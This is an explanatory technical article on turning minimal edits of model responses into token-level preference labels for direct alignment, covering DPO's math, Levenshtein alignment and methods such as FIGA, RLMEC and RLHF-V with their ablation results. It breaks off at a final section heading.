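# Token-level preference labels from minimal edits in direct alignment

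## Preference labels, edits and the tokens they mark

Token-level preference labels mark individual tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model's response as good or bad. These labels can come from minimal edits, in which a person or a model corrects a response by changing only what is needed to fix the fault. A program then compares the two versions and labels the tokens that differ. Researchers use the labels in direct alignment, a family of methods that adjust a model from preference data without first training a separate reward model.

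Most preference data are coarser than token-level labels. An annotator reads two complete responses and picks one, and the data record only that choice. What an edit adds depends on how the training loss uses that choice.

### From next-token prediction to DPO

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A response $y$ grows as the computer draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

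$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step after pretraining, directly increases this sum for good responses written by people or a stronger model. It does so by raising the log-probability of every token in them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe this as essentially imitation, since the model copies demonstrations and gets no examples of what to avoid. Training also gives every token in a demonstration equal weight, whether it conveys a fact or is only a matter of phrasing.

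In the standard procedure for collecting preference pairs, the model generates two responses to one prompt, and an annotator picks the chosen response $y_w$ over the rejected response $y_l$. This gives a whole-response label, which records that one text is better but not which parts matter. Early pipelines fitted a reward model to many such labels and then tuned the language model by reinforcement learning to increase its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) how to tune the language model without a separate reward model.

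It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Now suppose one wants the model that earns the highest reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a frozen starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution, and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the model:

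$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ is a normalising term that is expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. Both responses answer the same prompt, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

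Each fraction inside a logarithm compares the trained model with the reference model on one response, and its logarithm is that response's log-ratio. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

### One label spread over every token

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is its log-ratio:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

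The loss depends only on the totals, so it is the same whether a log-ratio of 2 comes from a single token whose term is 2 or from two hundred tokens whose terms are 0.01 each.

The gradient also gives equal weight to every token within a response. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's log-probability is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for every token in the chosen response and $+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for every token in the rejected one, regardless of position. When training begins, the model and its reference agree, so $\Delta$ is zero, and if $\beta$ is 0.1, the derivative has magnitude 0.05. In a chosen response of 300 tokens, the one word that decided the annotator's choice gets the same 0.05 multiplier as the other 299. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise states that the gradient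 flows through every position of both responses, with no masking.

Tokens with the same multiplier can still get updates of different sizes. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability at the model's output layer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.2 therefore gets a gradient eighty times as large as one with a probability of 0.99. This favours tokens to which the model gave low probability, which may not be the ones the annotator objected to.

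Over a large dataset, some of the misdirected pressure should even out, since training pushes a phrase both ways if it appears as often in rejected responses as in chosen ones. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO with each token as a separate decision and shows that training implicitly fits a reward for every token, so DPO already performs some credit assignment (working out which tokens were responsible for the result). It is unclear how far to trust these token rewards, because many different divisions of the reward among tokens fit the same preferences. *Se-DPO* (2026), which reads token credit off DPO's own log-ratios, acknowledges that it adopts one of these divisions by convention.

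### Two responses, each partly right

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a question about the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. One response names oxygen, silicon and iron. The other names oxygen, silicon and calcium, and adds that oxygen makes up about 46.6% of the crust. Both are wrong about the third element, which is aluminum. An annotator may well prefer the second response for its percentage, and DPO then favours "calcium" along with the percentage.

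One long response is rarely better than another in every respect. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that this makes the choice hard for the annotator and the label noisy. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the pair itself in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Two separately generated texts differ in many ways that have nothing to do with why one is better, and training has to separate the relevant differences from the rest. The problem is worst for the rejected response, which may contain valid facts and correct intermediate sums, as Dutulescu and colleagues point out, and standard DPO penalizes those too.

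Structured output is the extreme case, because nearly every token in a preference pair can be irrelevant to the preference. *TAB-PO* (2026) deals with models that extract records from text, where a wrong relation label can make a record wrong even when its field names, brackets and punctuation are all correct.

A correction removes much of the guesswork about what is wrong with a response. An editor who changes "iron" to "aluminum" identifies both the wrong word and its replacement.

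### From an edit to token labels

To label the tokens in two versions of a text, a program has to match the tokens of one version to those of the other. Comparing them position by position fails when the editor adds or removes a word, because all the later tokens shift. The usual tool is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

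For example, "oxygen, silicon and iron" might be corrected to "oxygen, silicon and aluminum", with each word and the comma counting as one token. The program fills in a table where each cell holds the distance between the original's tokens up to that row and the correction's tokens up to that column.

| | (empty) | oxygen | , | silicon | and | aluminum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
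| **oxygen** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **,** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **silicon** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **and** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **iron** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The top row counts the insertions that build the correction from nothing, and the left-hand column counts the deletions that reduce the original to nothing. Every other cell takes the smallest of three values:

- the cell above plus 1, which deletes a token of the original;
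- the cell to the left plus 1, which inserts a token of the correction;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 0 if the two tokens match and plus 1 if they do not.

"Oxygen" matches "oxygen", so that cell copies the 0 on its diagonal. The comma, "silicon" and "and" do the same. The last cell compares "iron" with "aluminum". Coming from above or from the left gives 1 + 1 = 2, and coming along the diagonal gives 0 + 1 = 1. The smallest of these is the distance, 1.

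The distance alone labels nothing. For that the program starts at the bottom right-hand corner and retraces the moves that produced each value, a step that the textbook chapter *Regular Expressions, Tokenization, Edit Distance* calls a backtrace. Here the path runs straight up the diagonal, through one substitution and four free matches:

| Original | Correction | Operation | Token labels |
|---|---|---|---|
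| oxygen | oxygen | shared | neutral |
| , | , | shared | neutral |
| silicon | silicon | shared | neutral |
| and | and | shared | neutral |
| iron | aluminum | substitution: "iron" deleted, "aluminum" inserted | "iron" bad, "aluminum" good |

In the textbook chapter, a substitution counts as 2, the same as one deletion plus one insertion. Under that rule the distance here is 2, and several paths tie but give the same labels. But if an editor cuts one "very" from "very very common", two alignments tie with different labels, and the program must choose which "very" to label bad. Tokenization also affects the alignment. If the model's vocabulary splits "aluminum" into two pieces, the alignment has one substitution and one insertion, and both pieces are labeled good.

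Some methods don't need to align the complete texts. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, take the first token at which the editor's replacement differs from the model's text. They extend the span only while the model's next token still repeats the original. Their corrected spans average fewer than two tokens.

However the program finds them, the labels mark differences between the two responses, and not every difference is an error. In the crust example, the full response goes on to say that iron contributes to the Earth's magnetic field and core composition. Once the editor changes the answer from iron to aluminum, that remark no longer fits, so the editor replaces it with a passage about clays and feldspars. Any alignment of the two responses will label "magnetic" and "field" as bad, even though the remark about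 iron was true.

In the five-token example, plain DPO acts only on the edited tokens, even without labels. The first four tokens are the same in both versions and follow the same text, so their terms in the two log-ratios cancel, and the gap $\Delta$ depends only on "aluminum" versus "iron". In the full response, the terms cancel only up to the first edit. The next sentence, about oxygen and silicon, is identical in both versions, but it follows "aluminum" in one and "iron" in the other, so its probabilities differ and its terms don't cancel. Training pushes its probability up after the right answer and down after the wrong one, even though it needed no correction. Weighted forms of DPO address this by multiplying each token's term by a token weight.

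### Three choices that are easy to confuse

"Training on edits" involves at least three separate decisions. The first is whether the edits come from a paid annotator, a user fixing a draft for their own purposes, or a model. The second is whether to use the original and edited texts as a preference pair or the edited text alone as an example to imitate. The third is whether the loss treats edited tokens differently from shared ones.

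These questions are independent, and published methods combine different answers to them. For instance, *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies corrections that users make in deployed assistants, but does not single out the edited tokens in the loss.

| Work | Who edits | Do the two versions form a pair? | Does the loss treat edited tokens differently? |
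|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |
| Yakovleva and colleagues | A script, a language model or both | No, the corrected spans are the targets | Yes |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Yes | No |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | The model itself, after annotators mark the spans they dislike | Yes, at each step of a chain of edits | No |
| Misra and colleagues | A user, simulated in the experiments | In some of their methods | No |

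Confusing preference labels, edits and the tokens they mark leads to bad inferences. Suppose a team trains one model on edited pairs with a token-weighted loss and another on independent pairs (two responses that the model generated separately) with plain DPO, and the model trained on edits does better. The token weights might explain the improvement, but so might the similarity of the two texts, or an editor that writes better than the model being trained. Misra and colleagues stress that the origin of the texts also affects both the theory and the results. In an independent pair, both responses typically come from the reference model, while in an edited pair one of them comes from the editor.

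### Four views on how to use edits

Guo and colleagues (FIGA) and Yakovleva and colleagues train on the edited tokens. A correction shows which words were wrong and what should replace them, so on this view the loss should concentrate on those words and change the rest of the response as little as possible.

D'Oosterlinck et al. and CH-Wang et al. use edits to make better preference pairs. Two versions of one text differ in few irrelevant respects, and a model can learn from that contrast through an ordinary whole-response loss.

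Misra and colleagues use the corrections that people already make when working with writing and coding assistants. They treat each correction as a demonstration of the text the user wanted, as a preference for the edited version over the draft, or as a penalty measured by edit distance. They prove that the best of these options depends on the user, the data and the model.

Other researchers still collect preferences between two independent responses and rely on training to find the words that mattered. Their theoretical support comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who found that DPO fits token rewards from whole-response labels. Methods such as *Se-DPO* and GAW-PO refine the result with token weights computed from log-ratios or gradients, without an editor.

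## Raising and lowering the probability of edited tokens directly

The most direct way to learn from a correction is to make the editor's words more likely, make the words they replaced less likely, and leave the rest of the response alone. Guo and colleagues built their method, FIGA, on this idea in 2023.

If a few words made a response bad, a loss on those words should be enough to correct it, with less risk to what the model already does well. The editor starts from the model's own text, so the new words mostly appear in sentences the model could plausibly have written. A model trained to imitate an unrelated reference answer also has to learn that answer's vocabulary, order and length, much of which has nothing to do with why the answer is good.

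### From generating edits to weighting tokens

Before FIGA, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) used edit operations to align models in *Second Thoughts are Best*. They took pairs of texts, one that violated human values and one that did not, and inferred a chain of edits from the first to the second. They fine-tuned a language model to generate such chains and then refined it with reinforcement learning. The method did well on three value-alignment benchmarks, and because the model wrote out its editing steps, a person could inspect and correct them.

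Guo and colleagues credit this work for their use of Levenshtein distance, but FIGA uses the edit operations only to set token weights during training. The trained model generates its answer in one pass.

### Building the edited pairs

Guo and colleagues gathered prompts with good reference answers from five public preference and instruction datasets. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answered each prompt, and a publicly available reward model scored both its answer and the reference. They kept a prompt only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the gap exceeded 3.5. This limits training to prompts that Alpaca answers badly and for which a much better answer exists.

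ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo) then compared the two answers and picked the main fault in Alpaca's, which could be inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or irrelevant content. Each fault had its own revision prompt. For an inaccurate answer, the prompt told ChatGPT to bring in the correct content from the reference, keep the original structure, and keep the edit distance as low as possible. Because the reference supplied the correct content, ChatGPT didn't have to know the right answer itself.

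This produced 17,333 edited pairs, at an estimated cost of about $21 in ChatGPT fees. On average, Alpaca's answers scored −1.07, the revisions 1.78 and the references 3.94. The revisions closed a little over half of the quality gap with about half the edit operations needed to turn Alpaca's answer into the reference (39 against 76).

### The loss

Levenshtein alignment of the original $y_l$ with the revision $y_w$ supplies the good, bad and neutral labels, and FIGA gives each label its own token weight:

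$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIGA}} = -\,\alpha \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{good}} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{shared}} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) \;+\; \beta \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{bad}} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Guo and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0$. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) Because $\gamma$ is zero, shared tokens do not contribute to the loss.

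Suppose that after "oxygen, silicon and" the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.6 and "aluminum" a probability of 0.2. The loss for this correction is $-\log 0.2 + 0.5 \log 0.6$, or about $1.61 - 0.26 = 1.35$. Training lowers the loss by both raising the probability of "aluminum" and lowering the probability of "iron".

DPO compares the two responses in the same pair inside a sigmoid, so its gradient shrinks as the gap between their log-ratios grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier on every token falls from 0.05 when the gap is zero to about 0.012 when it reaches 20. FIGA's weights, by contrast, stay at 1 and 0.5 however well the model has learned the pair. A weakness of both methods is that the loss can fall while the better text becomes less likely, if the worse text loses probability fast enough.

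FIGA also uses no reference model. This saves memory, but the loss has no term that measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The only protection against drift is that most tokens have a weight of zero, and even their probabilities can shift, because every update changes parameters that all tokens depend on.

### Why penalising tokens is unstable

The loss term for good tokens reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the token a probability of 1. The term for bad tokens has no minimum, because $\log p$ approaches minus infinity as the token's probability $p$ approaches zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss by making an unlikely bad token even less likely.

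The gradient also grows as the probability $p$ of a bad token falls. It scales with $1 - p$, so with a weight of 0.5 it rises from 0.2 when $p$ is 0.6 to 0.495 when $p$ is 0.01. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies a further difficulty, that such a loss lowers the probability of one token without specifying which others should rise.

In practice the model's existing preferences settle that. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and apply one gradient step of size 1 to the model's output scores, penalising either the rarest token or the commonest:

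| Token | Before | After penalising C | After penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| B | 9% | 4.3% | 10.7% |
| C | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Token C has a probability of only 1%, but penalising it also halves the probability of B, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to A. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse the less likely the penalised text already is. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where it reduces the variety of a model's answers. Penalising A instead raises the probabilities of both B and C.

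Guo and colleagues had no such theory, but they knew that training on negative examples tends to be unstable, so they added a filter. FIGA penalises a bad token only if its negative log-likelihood is below 0.6, which means a probability above $e^{-0.6}$, or about 0.55. They chose these tokens because they are mistakes the model makes with some confidence. As the three-token example shows, the threshold also affects where the removed probability goes. A token with more than half of the probability must be the model's first choice, so FIGA penalises only first choices, and the probability it takes away goes to the alternatives.

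The drawback is that FIGA leaves many errors unpenalized. If the model had given "iron" a probability of 0.4, FIGA would have raised the probability of "aluminum" without directly lowering that of "iron".

An alternative to a threshold is a penalty that shrinks as the token becomes rare. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), the push on a sampled token is proportional to $p(1-p)$ rather than to $1-p$. When the token's probability $p$ is 0.01, the push is about 0.01 instead of 0.99.

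### What FIGA achieved

Guo and colleagues averaged seven measures: the reward model's score on held-out prompts, MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions), two tests of social bias, and two sets of open-ended prompts whose answers ChatGPT rated from 1 to 10.

They compared FIGA with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm). They also compared it with CoH, which trains on responses prefixed with a label of good or bad, and RRHF, which trains the model to give better responses higher probability. The right-hand column below is recalculated from the published scores, leaving out TruthfulQA.

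| Method | Average | TruthfulQA | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.1 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| CoH | 31.3 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| PPO, same data | 31.5 | 30.1 | 31.7 |
| RRHF | 32.7 | 32.9 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 32.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| PPO, 85,000 examples | 33.1 | 36.7 | 32.6 |
| FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |

(The published averages for CoH and RRHF appear to have changed places. The table gives the values that follow from their individual scores.)

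FIGA came first, 2.2 points ahead of DPO and 1.8 ahead of a PPO run with nearly five times as much data. Guo and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time:

| Variant | Average | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| FIGA | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| No penalty on bad tokens ($\beta = 0$) | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Weights for good and bad tokens taken from reward scores | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Shared tokens also trained ($\gamma = 0.3$) | 33.0 | 33.2 |
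| No penalty; good tokens are words absent from the original | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| No filtering of prompts by reward | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| No penalty; ChatGPT picks the good tokens | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| No penalty; ChatGPT grades the tokens | 31.4 | 33.0 |
| No revision; the reference answer is the target | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| Penalty only on bad tokens with probability below 0.55 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| Penalty on all bad tokens | 28.1 | 28.8 |

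Removing the filter on bad tokens lowered the score most, by 6.8 points, while removing the penalty altogether lowered it by just 0.7 points. The filter therefore adds little beyond keeping the penalty from doing harm. Without the filter, the model ended up well below the untrained Alpaca, and its MMLU score fell to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Penalising only the unlikely tokens was nearly as damaging, much as one would expect from the squeezing effect.

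So most of the gain comes from the positive half of the loss, and its size depends on the data. Training on revisions instead of reference answers added 3.8 points, and choosing prompts that Alpaca handled badly added 2.8. When trained on reference answers, with the same loss and the same Levenshtein labels, FIGA did worse than no training at all. Aligning two separately written texts marks many tokens that have nothing to do with quality.

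Training the shared tokens at a weight of 0.3 lowered the score by 1.9 points. The three other ways of picking good tokens all ran without a penalty, so the fair comparison is with 34.2, and they scored 1.5 to 2.8 points lower. Asking ChatGPT which words mattered worked less well than comparing the two texts mechanically, or even listing the new words.

### How far to trust the average

TruthfulQA accounts for about 46% of FIGA's lead over DPO, but it is also by far the most erratic of the seven measures. The score fell from Alpaca's 33.7 to 26.3 after training on 4,000 edited pairs, then rose to 33.2 with 8,000 pairs and 42.0 with all 17,333. Resisting misconceptions is a legitimate aim of alignment, and a gain of eight points may well be real. But Guo and colleagues report only one score per variant, with no repeated runs, so it's hard to rank the components using a benchmark that varies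 this much.

Without TruthfulQA, FIGA still leads by about one point. The benefit of the penalty disappears, and the advantage of Levenshtein alignment over a simple list of new words shrinks from 1.5 points to about half a point. The benefit of revision, at 1.9 points, and the damage from an unfiltered penalty both remain, so these two findings are the most reliable.

The average also oddly mixes ratings from 1 to 10 with percentages, so DPO's 7.7 and FIGA's 8.3 on one set of open-ended prompts count as a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Multiplying both sets of ratings by ten would increase FIGA's lead over DPO from 2.2 to 3.8.

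Three people also compared answers to 30 prompts. They preferred FIGA to DPO on 73% of the prompts, but to supervised fine-tuning on only 57% (17 of 30), which is well within the range of chance. Supervised fine-tuning had come last on the overall average, in large part because of its 22.0 on TruthfulQA.

These edits may not be minimal. They average 39 operations, which is a lot for texts of this length (ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per example). When human judges looked at 20 of Alpaca's answers before training, the most common fault was missing detail, at 35%, which is fixed by adding sentences. In such a revision, most of the good tokens belong to new passages, and FIGA's loss on them is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The results therefore support training on what an editor added, which is a broader claim than that correcting a few words is enough.

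### RLMEC: token rewards from a model that rewrites

FIGA needs a revision for every training response. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLMEC, which trains a model to write the corrections for reasoning tasks. RLMEC starts with wrong solutions from the model being improved. Claude 2 finds the first wrong step in each and rewrites the solution with as few changes as possible. The correction model learns to do the same from these examples.

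This rewriting model serves as the reward model. Given the question, the correct solution and the attempted solution, it assigns each token of the attempt a probability, which is high if the token belongs in the corrected version and low if it needs replacing. Subtracting 0.5 turns the probability into a reward. Chen and colleagues clip the rewards to between −0.1 and 0 in wrong solutions and to between 0 and 0.5 in right ones, so the largest penalty is a fifth of the largest reward. A second term trains the model to imitate the rewritten solution, with extra weight on the edited tokens.

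RLMEC raised a 13-billion-parameter model's average score from 64.7 to 68.6 on question answering and from 41.0 to 44.3 on mathematics. As with FIGA, the ablations suggest that most of the gain comes from imitation. Removing the token-level supervision changed each of four benchmarks by less than one point, while removing the imitation term cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 58.2% to 7.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.1 in mathematics after plain fine-tuning that included the rewritten solutions, and 38.2 with the full method.

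Chen and colleagues also ran FIGA on question answering, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 58.9 to 54.9 and the larger model's from 64.7 to 55.2. A weak result for a competing method should usually be discounted, but two of FIGA's authors also worked on RLMEC, so unfamiliarity with FIGA is unlikely to explain the drop. The conditions were different, however, because these models had already been fine-tuned on the same kind of question. The decisive error in a multiple-choice problem may also be just one letter at the end. FIGA's gains on general instructions evidently don't carry over to every task.

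### Later work: a bounded penalty or none

Two studies from late 2026 keep the idea of learning from minimal edits and handle bad tokens in opposite ways.

Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Edit, Don't Imitate*, use only the penalty on wrong answers to train models that solve geometry problems from diagrams. A teacher model receives the wrong answer, a description of the diagram, a correct solution and an instruction to fix the errors with the smallest possible edits. The method computes the teacher's probability for each token of the wrong answer, without having it write the correction. Training then lowers the probability of each token to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does, which is about 2% of tokens. Unlike FIGA's loss, this one stops penalizing a token once the student's probability has dropped to the teacher's.

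The instruction to edit minimally is important. In one 515-token answer, a teacher without it disfavoured 224 tokens, many in correct passages. With the instruction, the disagreement narrowed to the phrase that named the wrong side of a triangle as the hypotenuse. The full method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the Geometry3K benchmark from 32% to 55%.

Training collapsed, though, when Ye and colleagues penalised a random 2% of tokens instead, or applied the loss to every token. It also collapsed without the separate reward for correct answers, similar to what happened to RLMEC without imitation. Lowering the probability of bad tokens seems to require also raising the probability of good ones.

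Yakovleva and colleagues dropped the penalty. They wanted a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in a given language or avoid commas. An editor replaces a token or two at the first violation, and the model continues from the corrected text, repeating until the whole trace complies. The model therefore writes the text around each correction, whereas in FIGA ChatGPT wrote the whole revision. *InT* (2026) uses a similar design for mathematics, in which a model uses a reference solution to find its own first wrong step and propose a replacement.

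This study contains the cleanest evidence for training on edited tokens alone, because both training runs use the same texts. The untrained model, Qwen3-32B, complied with 13% of the instructions. Training on every token of the corrected traces raised that to 40%, and training on the corrected spans alone raised it to 87%. For three kinds of instruction absent from training, the figures were 5% and 68%. A likely reason is that averaging the loss over every token dilutes the corrections. If ten tokens out of a thousand are corrections, almost all of the loss comes from text that the model would have written anyway.

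The edit-trained model's training objective also included a term that kept the model close to the original on the uncorrected text. Without that term, its results varied more from run to run, but it still outperformed the model trained on every token. However, accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics fell slightly, from 61% to 57%.

Correcting new mistakes throughout training, rather than a fixed set collected at the start, raised compliance to 97% but halved the success rate on unfamiliar instructions, to 34%. Most of the instructions concern form, and a script can check several of them, so finding the faulty token is much easier than in a misleading paragraph of advice. Yakovleva and colleagues also describe a version of their method that treats each correction as a DPO preference pair, but they have not yet compared it with the original.

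## Giving edited tokens more weight in the DPO loss

DPO can also use token labels by giving edited tokens more weight than shared ones. The weighted loss keeps DPO's sigmoid and reference model, both of which FIGA lacks.

How much the weights change depends on what plain DPO already does with an edited pair.

### What plain DPO does with shared tokens

Write $d_t(y)$ for the term that the token at position $t$ adds to the log-ratio of response $y$. DPO's gap $\Delta$ is the sum of these terms over the chosen response minus their sum over the rejected one. If the two responses first differ at position $k$, the terms before it are equal and cancel, as in the five-token example about the Earth's crust:

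$$\Delta = \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \ge k} d_t(y_l)$$

The cancelled terms are equal for any values of the model's parameters, so their gradients cancel too. Plain DPO therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the shared opening. That probability can still change, but only because training on the other tokens updates the same parameters.

After the first edit the cancellation is no longer exact. Let $s$ be a later token that both responses contain, and let $c_w$ and $c_l$ be the text before it in the chosen and rejected response. Together the two copies of $s$ push the model in the direction

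$$\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x, c_w) - \nabla \log \pi(s \mid x, c_l)$$

If the edit hardly affects how the model predicts $s$, the two gradients are almost equal and mostly cancel. Suppose an editor changes "two dogs" to "one dog" in a photo description. A remark about the weather three sentences later probably gets very little net training, while the words right after "dog" may get a good deal.

*TAB-PO* gives the same derivation for structured records, where the punctuation and field names after the first edit absorb part of each update. It introduces the term "gradient dilution" for this. But counting tokens tends to overstate the dilution, because a shared token's two gradients can largely cancel even when the contexts differ.

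### What the weights change

With weights $u_t$ on the chosen response and $v_t$ on the rejected one, the gap becomes

$$\Delta' = \sum_t u_t\, d_t(y_w) - \sum_t v_t\, d_t(y_l)$$

If shared tokens have the same weight in both responses, the tokens before the first edit still cancel. The weights then affect only the balance between the edited tokens and the shared tokens after the first edit.

When the correction falls at the end of a response, almost no shared tokens follow it. Giving the edited tokens a weight of 5 then multiplies the whole gap by about 5, which is equivalent to plain DPO with $\beta$ about five times as large. Comparing weighted and plain DPO therefore partly compares two values of $\beta$, unless the researchers tune $\beta$ separately for each.

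### RLHF-V: human corrections of image descriptions

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used a weighted DPO loss to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and often describe things that are not there. Annotators rewrote the false segments in about 1,400 responses from the model Muffin. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

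In place of the log-probability of a response, the loss uses a weighted average over its tokens:

$$s(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{shared}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{edited}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$. The divisor $N$ is the number of shared tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of edited ones, and it stops longer responses from getting larger scores.

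If an annotator replaces 4 tokens in a 60-token response, the edited tokens make up 7% (4/60) of the total weight when all tokens are weighted equally, and 26% (20/76) when each edited token has a weight of 5. If the first edit comes at token 31, the 30 tokens before it cancel, and raising the weight from 1 to 5 increases the edited share of what remains from 13% (4/30) to 43% (20/46).

Dividing by $N$ also makes the sigmoid factor in the gradient shrink more slowly during training. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of each of the 4 new tokens by 3 and lowers that of each of the 4 old tokens by 3. Plain DPO adds these changes up to a gap of 24. At the $\beta$ of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used, the sigmoid factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.000006, so training on this pair has practically stopped. Under the weighted average, the gap is $5 \times 24 / 76 \approx 1.6$, and the factor is still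 about 0.31.

Dividing by $N$ can also undo the cancellation in the shared opening. If an annotator deletes a false phrase of 6 tokens from a 60-token response, $N$ is 54 for the chosen version and $54 + 30 = 84$ for the rejected one. Each token in the opening has a weight of 1/54 in the chosen version and 1/84 in the rejected one, which leaves a net upward push of about a third of its weight in the chosen version. A correction that adds words pushes the opening down.

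### How much the weights contributed

Yu and colleagues asked people to mark hallucinations in the models' answers to 146 prompts. Their ablations allow a rough breakdown of the improvement:

| Training | Responses with a hallucination | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 74.7% | |
| Fine-tuning on a visual question-answering dataset | 65.1% | −9.6 |
| The same, then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | −7.6 |
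| The same, with the weighted average in place of plain DPO | 55.5% | −2.0 |

Half of the improvement came from ordinary question-answering data, and most of the rest came from training on the corrections with plain DPO. The weighted loss added the last 2 points, or three responses out of 146. Fewer of its responses had errors about positions (7.5% against 11.6%), more had errors about numbers (14.4% against 11.6%), and the rate for objects was the same. It also led by about 2 points on MMHal-Bench, but 96 of the 146 prompts come from that benchmark, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Plain DPO lacks the division by $N$ too, so the difference may not be due to the weights alone.

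The best-known figure from RLHF-V is a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, which is the relative fall in the share of responses that mention objects not in the image, from 33.6% to 21.9%. Plain DPO on the same corrections also reached 21.9%.

Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 human rankings from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Their model, Muffin, hallucinated about as rarely with only 200 corrections as with roughly ten times as many rankings. But the rankings also came with different prompts, responses and annotators, while the corrections were edits of Muffin's own answers. When they trained a different model, LLaVA, on the corrections written for Muffin, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. Muffin's fell by 26%, though the question-answering data contributed to that drop.

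### Later work on hallucination in image descriptions

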